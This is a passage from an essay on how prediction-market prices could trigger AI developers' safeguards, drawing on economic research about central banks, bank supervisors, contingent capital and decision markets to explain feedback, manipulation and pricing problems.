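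A regulator would probably dislike this, because six times out of ten it would have to accept a 30% risk that it knew how to reduce to 5%. It would be tempted to overrule the draw in those cases, and once traders suspected that, the price would drop below 20 cents again. *Self-Destroying Prophecies?* (Birchler and Facchinetti, 2007) studies the same problem for bank supervisors and notes that an authority would randomise only if it didn't mind which way the draw went.

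The figure of 40% also works only for this particular danger. If the risk without safeguards were 40%, the safeguards would have to start 57% of the time to keep the price at 20 cents. The developer doesn't know which case it is in, since that is what it hoped to learn from the market. It could instead let the chance of a response rise evenly, from zero at 10 cents to certainty at 30 cents. If the safeguards always reduce the risk to 5%, this gives:

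| Risk without safeguards | Price | Chance that safeguards start |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 13.3 cents | 17% |
| 30% | 18.9 cents | 44% |
| 60% | 23.3 cents | 67% |

Each level of risk now has its own price, so the developer can infer the risk from the price. But doubling the risk from 30% to 60% raises the price by only about 4 cents, a change that ordinary noise could hide. The developer would also leave a 60% risk in place one time in three.

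Real traders arrive one after another, and a price can get stuck. Suppose the original contract stands at 19 cents. A trader who knows that the risk is 30% wants to buy, but a purchase that moves the price to 20 cents would start the safeguards and leave her with contracts worth 5 cents. So she holds off, and the risk stays at 30%. In Birchler and Facchinetti's model, prices stall just short of the trigger for a range of levels of danger, and the authority sometimes fails to act when it should. Uninformed traders can help, because one of them may push the price past the trigger by accident.

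### Central banks and bank supervisors

Economists first encountered this problem in monetary policy. Suppose a central bank wants 2% inflation and changes interest rates whenever private forecasts move away from 2%. If forecasters trust the bank to succeed, they will forecast 2% even when they see trouble coming, and the bank will get no warning of the trouble it is supposed to offset.

Bernanke and Woodford (1997) analysed proposals of this kind in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, considering forecasts from both professional forecasters and asset prices. They found that strict targeting is typically inconsistent with a rational expectations equilibrium, in which everyone's expectations about policy turn out to be right. They concluded that private forecasts may be useful but that a central bank must ultimately rely on its own model of the economy. In a blog post critical of their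 argument, Woolsey (2011) quotes them as accepting that a bank can keep private forecasts on target if it chooses its policy in some other way. A developer could similarly base its safeguards on its own tests and use the market as a check. If an incident contract stayed at 30 cents after the safeguards began, that would suggest traders doubted they worked.

Birchler and Facchinetti's main example is a supervisor who forces a bank to raise capital whenever the bank pays five percentage points more than the government to borrow. If raising capital always makes the bank safe, investors won't sell its debt cheaply enough to produce that gap. The supervisor therefore never acts, and the bank may fail.

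They compare this with a government that promises to keep its currency within a band. If traders fully believe the promise, their trading keeps the exchange rate inside the band and the central bank never has to intervene. The policy has then succeeded, because the government wanted to control the exchange rate itself. A developer wants to control the risk of an incident, and a low contract price doesn't stop a hacker from causing one.

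There is some evidence that investors anticipate official action. Birchler and Facchinetti cite a 2001 study by DeYoung, Flannery and others, which found that when examiners gave a troubled bank an unexpectedly bad rating, the market treated its debt as safer, apparently because investors expected supervisors to step in. Someone who read the debt's price as a measure of the bank's condition would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

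The signal can survive if the response is gradual. In a second example, the supervisor always halves whatever risk it infers. A price that implies a 3% chance of failure then means that the chance was 6% before the supervisor acted, and everyone's expectations are consistent. In Birchler and Facchinetti's formal model, more effort reduces the risk further but costs more. If each unit of effort costs *k* and a failure costs *v*, a supervisor facing an initial risk *q* will reduce it to

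√(*qk* / *v*)

With *k* at 1% of *v*, the supervisor's response reduces initial risks of 4%, 25% and 64% to 2%, 5% and 8%. The market price still rises with the initial risk, so the supervisor can work out the initial risk from the price. This fails if the supervisor always reduces the risk to the same level, such as zero, because every initial risk then produces the same price. It can also fail if acting has a fixed cost, because the response then jumps at some level of risk, as it does with a threshold trigger. Dividing the response into graded steps makes each jump smaller but doesn't remove the jumps.

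### Why a developer still needs its own tests

Bond, Goldstein and Prescott (2009), in *Market-Based Corrective Actions*, asked how much a decision-maker can learn from a price that already reflects the decision investors expect. In their example, a company's middling share price may mean either that the chief executive is bad and investors expect the board to replace him, or that he is mediocre and investors expect him to stay.

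The same ambiguity can arise with an incident contract. Suppose safeguards cut the risk by 15 percentage points, and the developer wants to use them whenever the risk without them is above 20%. A price of 10 cents could mean a risk of 10% and no response, or a risk of 25% and a response. The developer can tell these apart if its own tests are accurate to within 5 points, but not always if they are accurate only to within 10, because a test result of 17% would fit both. In Bond and colleagues' model, the decision-maker's own error must be less than half the effect of its action, which here is 7.5 points. When its information is much worse than that, no consistent price exists, and they interpret this as a breakdown in trading.

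In a model where the market knows the company's true state perfectly, the decision-maker still needs good information of its own. A market can therefore add to a developer's capability tests but can't replace them.

Promising in advance to follow a rule based only on the price does not solve this. A suitable rule can guarantee that a consistent price exists, but it has to give every level of risk a different price. Bond and colleagues prove that such a rule departs from what the decision-maker would choose with full information. In the example, it would make the wrong choice over a range of risks at least 15 points wide.

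A second contract, on whether the developer will act, works better. Suppose the incident contract costs 10 cents. If the action contract costs nothing, the risk without safeguards is 10%. If the action contract costs $1, the risk without safeguards is 25%. Bond and colleagues show that in their model this works no matter how poor the decision-maker's own information is. The method requires an action that outsiders can verify, so a developer would have to say publicly when its safeguards started. Traders would also have to price both contracts well, and many AI contracts barely have enough trading to price a single contract well.

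### Price triggers for bank capital

After the 2008 financial crisis, the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales proposed regulating large banks with a trigger based on the price of credit default swaps, a kind of insurance that pays out if a bank fails to repay its debts. If the insurance on a bank became too expensive, the bank would have to sell new shares until the price of the insurance came back down. If that took too long, the regulator would step in. Hart and Zingales compared the scheme to a margin account, where a broker demands more cash from an investor whose holdings lose value.

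The alternatives to market triggers had done badly. US law already required regulators to restrict or close banks whose accounts fell below set standards, but *Contingent Capital* (Prescott, 2011) reports that the government's deposit insurance fund still had losses equal to about 24% of failed banks' assets in the crisis, not counting Washington Mutual. Washington Mutual still met the standard for "well capitalized" on 25 September 2008, the day regulators closed it. *On the Design of Contingent Capital with Market Trigger* (Sundaresan and Wang, 2010) adds that managers may put off raising capital in the hope of a bailout, and that political pressure or fear of a false alarm may stop regulators from acting in time. AI developers and their regulators could easily behave the same way.

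Hart and Zingales also avoid the all-or-nothing response that causes most of the trouble. A bank can sell some shares, see whether the price of insurance against its default falls, and sell more if it doesn't. But if traders were sure that every bank would raise whatever it needed, the insurance would cost no more for a very weak bank than for a slightly weak one, and it might never become expensive enough to trigger the share sales. In practice, a bank may fail before it can sell the shares, so the trigger would respond partly to doubts about the rescue and partly to the bank's original condition.

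Sundaresan and Wang studied contingent capital, bank debt that automatically turns into shares when a price crosses a threshold. They advise against using the price of default insurance as the trigger. Contingent capital protects the bank's other lenders, so insurance on their loans may stay cheap until traders think the protection is no longer enough. They consider the share price a better trigger, but show that even then there may be no consistent share price, or more than one.

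Prescott illustrates both problems with a simple example, scaled here to billions. A bank owes $1 billion, has 1 billion shares, and must convert all of that debt into new shares if its share price falls to $1.50.

| Value of the bank | New shares at conversion | Share price without conversion | Share price with conversion | Consistent prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.8 billion | 1 billion | $1.80 | $1.40 | Both |
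| $2.4 billion | 0.5 billion | $1.40 | $1.60 | Neither |

The second row has the same problem as the incident contract, because the response moves the price back across the threshold. The first row also has an AI equivalent. Suppose a contract pays if testers find a dangerous ability by December, and a price of 20 cents starts extra testing. If the chance of finding one is 15% with ordinary testing and 30% with extra testing, prices of 15 and 30 cents would each match the chance under the testing they lead to. Which price prevails may depend on what traders expect, so a manipulator would only need to change those expectations.

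Pennacchi and Tchistyi (2019), in *On Equilibrium When Contingent Capital Has a Market Trigger*, found an error in a theorem in Sundaresan and Wang (2015). They show that when conversion hurts shareholders, there can be a single consistent price, rather than several as Sundaresan and Wang had claimed. Multiple prices may therefore be less common than the earlier work suggested. The correction is less reassuring for the incident contract, which resembles the case where conversion helps shareholders.

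Laboratory markets suggest what can happen when theory predicts no single price. In experiments that Prescott ran with Douglas Davis and Oleg Korenok, participants traded an asset whose value changed if its price crossed a trigger. Trading didn't collapse, but prices strayed from the asset's true value and the trigger often fired when it shouldn't have. For some ranges of true value, the outcome was wrong more than half the time. When crossing the trigger lowered the asset's value, most errors occurred in cases just above the threshold, where a mistake may be tolerable.

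### Forecasting something the safeguards don't change

Sundaresan and Wang solve this by designing the conversion so that it doesn't change the share price at the trigger. Similarly, a developer can forecast an event that its safeguards don't affect. Protecting a model's weights makes theft less likely but doesn't change how well the model does research. A contract on whether a model will complete 80% of a set of research projects can therefore cost 60 cents both before and after the developer improves its security.

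The threshold then needs converting. If safeguards are worthwhile when the chance of an attack is above 4%, and an attack has a 10% chance of happening once the ability exists and almost none before, the threshold for the capability contract is

4% / 10% = 40%

The 10% is a judgement that no market has supplied, so this makes the price easier to interpret but the threshold less certain.

Capability contracts don't help when the response is to pause, because a pause delays the capability. A small developer could avoid this problem by using a contract on whether any company will reach the milestone. Birchler and Facchinetti mention a job applicant who turns down an offer because the company's share price has just collapsed. She can rely on the price because her own decision hardly affects it. A developer far behind the leaders is in a similar position, but the leading developer isn't, because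 its pause could delay the milestone.

Birchler and Facchinetti propose another approach, a security whose payout falls when the authority acts, by just enough to offset the benefit of the action. In the incident example, it would pay $1 if the year passed without an incident and without safeguards, but only about 74 cents if the year passed safely with safeguards. The security is worth about 70 cents either way (0.70 × $1 without safeguards and 0.95 × $0.74 with them), so its price still reflects the original 30% risk.

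The correct reduction is hard to set because it depends on the risk that the market is supposed to reveal. Birchler and Facchinetti would set it from the current price, and they show that informed traders still gain by correcting an error in that price. But the gain can be small. If the true risk were 20% and safeguards still cut it to a sixth of that level, a trader who bought at 70 cents would expect to make only about 1 cent per security. Bond and Goldstein (2009), in *Using Market Prices as a Guide for Government Intervention*, identify a related problem. When a government acts on prices, speculators may have less reason to trade on what they know, so the prices contain less information.

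### Contracts that are void if the developer acts

An exchange could also cancel the contract and return everyone's money if the safeguards start. The price then measures the risk without safeguards, because traders win or lose only if the developer doesn't start them. In the original example, the contract trades at 30 cents, the safeguards start, the exchange returns the money, and nobody's expectations were wrong.

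However, cancellation also removes the penalty for bad forecasts. If any price of 20 cents or more starts the safeguards, someone who pays 45 cents for a contract gets her money back, even if the true risk is 5%. A campaigner who wanted to trigger the safeguards would need cash but might lose only the interest on it. A trader who believed the risk was 30% would want to keep the price below 20 cents, because she would expect to gain 11 cents on each contract she bought at 19, but only if the exchange didn't cancel it.

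The price can also be misleading if the developer acts on other evidence. Suppose the developer starts the safeguards whenever its private tests look bad. The contract then stays in force only when the tests look good, so traders will price it for a safer model than the average one.

### Pricing the outcome of each choice

A decision market extends this idea to every option. One contract pays if the developer adds safeguards and an incident follows, and another pays if the developer doesn't add them and an incident follows. The exchange cancels the contract for the option the developer doesn't choose. Prices of 5 and 30 cents would suggest that safeguards reduce the risk by 25 percentage points, which is the number used in the cost-loss rule.

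Those prices can be badly wrong even if the traders make no mistakes. Suppose the model is equally likely to be dangerous or mild, and safeguards cut the risk to one-sixth in either case.

| Model | Risk without safeguards | Risk with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 54% | 9% |
| Mild | 6% | 1% |
| Average | 30% | 5% |

The developer's private tests will show whether its model is dangerous, and it will add safeguards only if it is. Traders know this policy but not the test results. They price the contract conditional on safeguards at 9 cents, because only a dangerous model would get them, and the contract conditional on no safeguards at 6 cents. Both prices are correct, yet an executive who compared them would wrongly conclude that safeguards raise the risk by three points. A conditional price reflects the developer's reasons for making a choice as well as the effects of that choice.

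Robin Hanson, the best-known advocate of decision markets, replies that this bias arises only if the decision-maker will know something relevant that traders don't. He proposes letting insiders trade, announcing when the decision will be made so that the last prices include everything known by then, and deciding a small share of cases at random. If the developer in the example published its test results before trading, the prices would be 54 and 9 cents for a dangerous model, or 6 and 1 cents for a mild one, and either pair would show the true effect.

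Publishing test results isn't always possible, because they may help attackers. Bond and colleagues also warn that a bank may give examiners less access if it knows they will publish their findings. Bond and Goldstein conclude in *Government Intervention and Information Aggregation by Prices* that a government learning from prices is better off limiting transparency in some respects. Letting employees trade would bring back the problems of insider trading, at least on a public exchange.

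Choosing at random has a firmer theoretical basis. If the developer always takes the option that looks safer, traders never have to answer for what they said about the other one. Yiling Chen and her co-authors proved in 2011 that a decision market can reliably reward honest forecasts about every option only if each option has some chance of being taken. Their market divides a trader's score by the probability of the option that the decision-maker took. If that probability is *φ* and the score is *S*, the trader's average reward from that option is

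*φ* × (*S* / *φ*) = *S*

so she can't gain by steering the decision. The chance can be very small, but it can't be zero.

Withholding the safeguards 1% of the time would raise the average risk by only a quarter of a percentage point, or $5 million of expected damage if an incident costs $2 billion. But in that 1% of cases, all trading gains and losses would be a hundred times larger. A market maker that could normally lose $693,000 could then lose $69 million, and traders would also have to put up far more money. If an incident followed, the developer would have to explain that it had withheld working safeguards to give its forecasters an incentive to be honest. Random choice is easier to defend when a mistake would do little harm, such as when a developer is choosing between two monitoring systems for a low-risk product.

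### How traders, rivals and developers might respond

A public price can change events even when no commitment depends on it. Nechepurenko (2026) argues in *Price as Focal Point* that many people may privately suspect something but hesitate to act until they see that others suspect it too. A market price gives them the same number to point to. After Joe Biden's debate with Donald Trump in June 2024, Polymarket's odds that Biden would withdraw rose from about 19% to roughly 50% by the next day. Donors and party officials were then reacting to the odds as well as the debate.

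Nechepurenko does not claim that the market caused Biden's withdrawal, and he expects only lasting price moves to have much influence. Trump's price rose by about 11 cents after the debate, but four hours later it was only 2 cents above its starting point. After the July attempt to assassinate him, it rose by about the same amount and stayed there. Nechepurenko predicts that the second move had more influence, but his index relies on trading data and some rough assumptions, and does not measure what donors or voters did.

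In AI, a high market price on a rival reaching a dangerous capability might lead regulators to prepare for it. But it might also lead other laboratories to speed up, which would make the forecast more likely to come true.

Developers have the most reason to change their behaviour in response to a trigger. Some changes would be welcome, such as adding safeguards early to keep the price of an incident contract low. Others would only affect how a contract settles. A developer could delay an announcement from December until January, or leave it to individual employees to say that a model is AGI. It could also stop looking for abilities it does not want to find or, if a tester examined its best system every three months, finish training a stronger one the week after a test.

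The nearest evidence of this behaviour comes from banks. Sundaresan and Wang cite Lehman Brothers, which used a transaction called "repo 105" to make its accounts look stronger. Lehman recorded short-term borrowing as sales of assets around the end of a quarter, when it had to report its debts, and reversed the transactions soon afterwards.

Traders would anticipate such tactics and pay less for the contract, just as they would if they expected an unreliable ruling. If they thought a developer had a 50% chance of reaching a capability by the end of the year, and a 40% chance of hiding it if it did, the price would be 30 cents and a commitment triggered at 40% would not take effect. The outside tester should therefore be able to examine internal systems at times the developer can't predict. Overlapping contracts with different deadlines would reduce the benefit of delaying an announcement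 by a few weeks. The commitment should also treat a refused or missed test as if the price had crossed the threshold, so that a developer can't avoid the safeguards by keeping the tester out.
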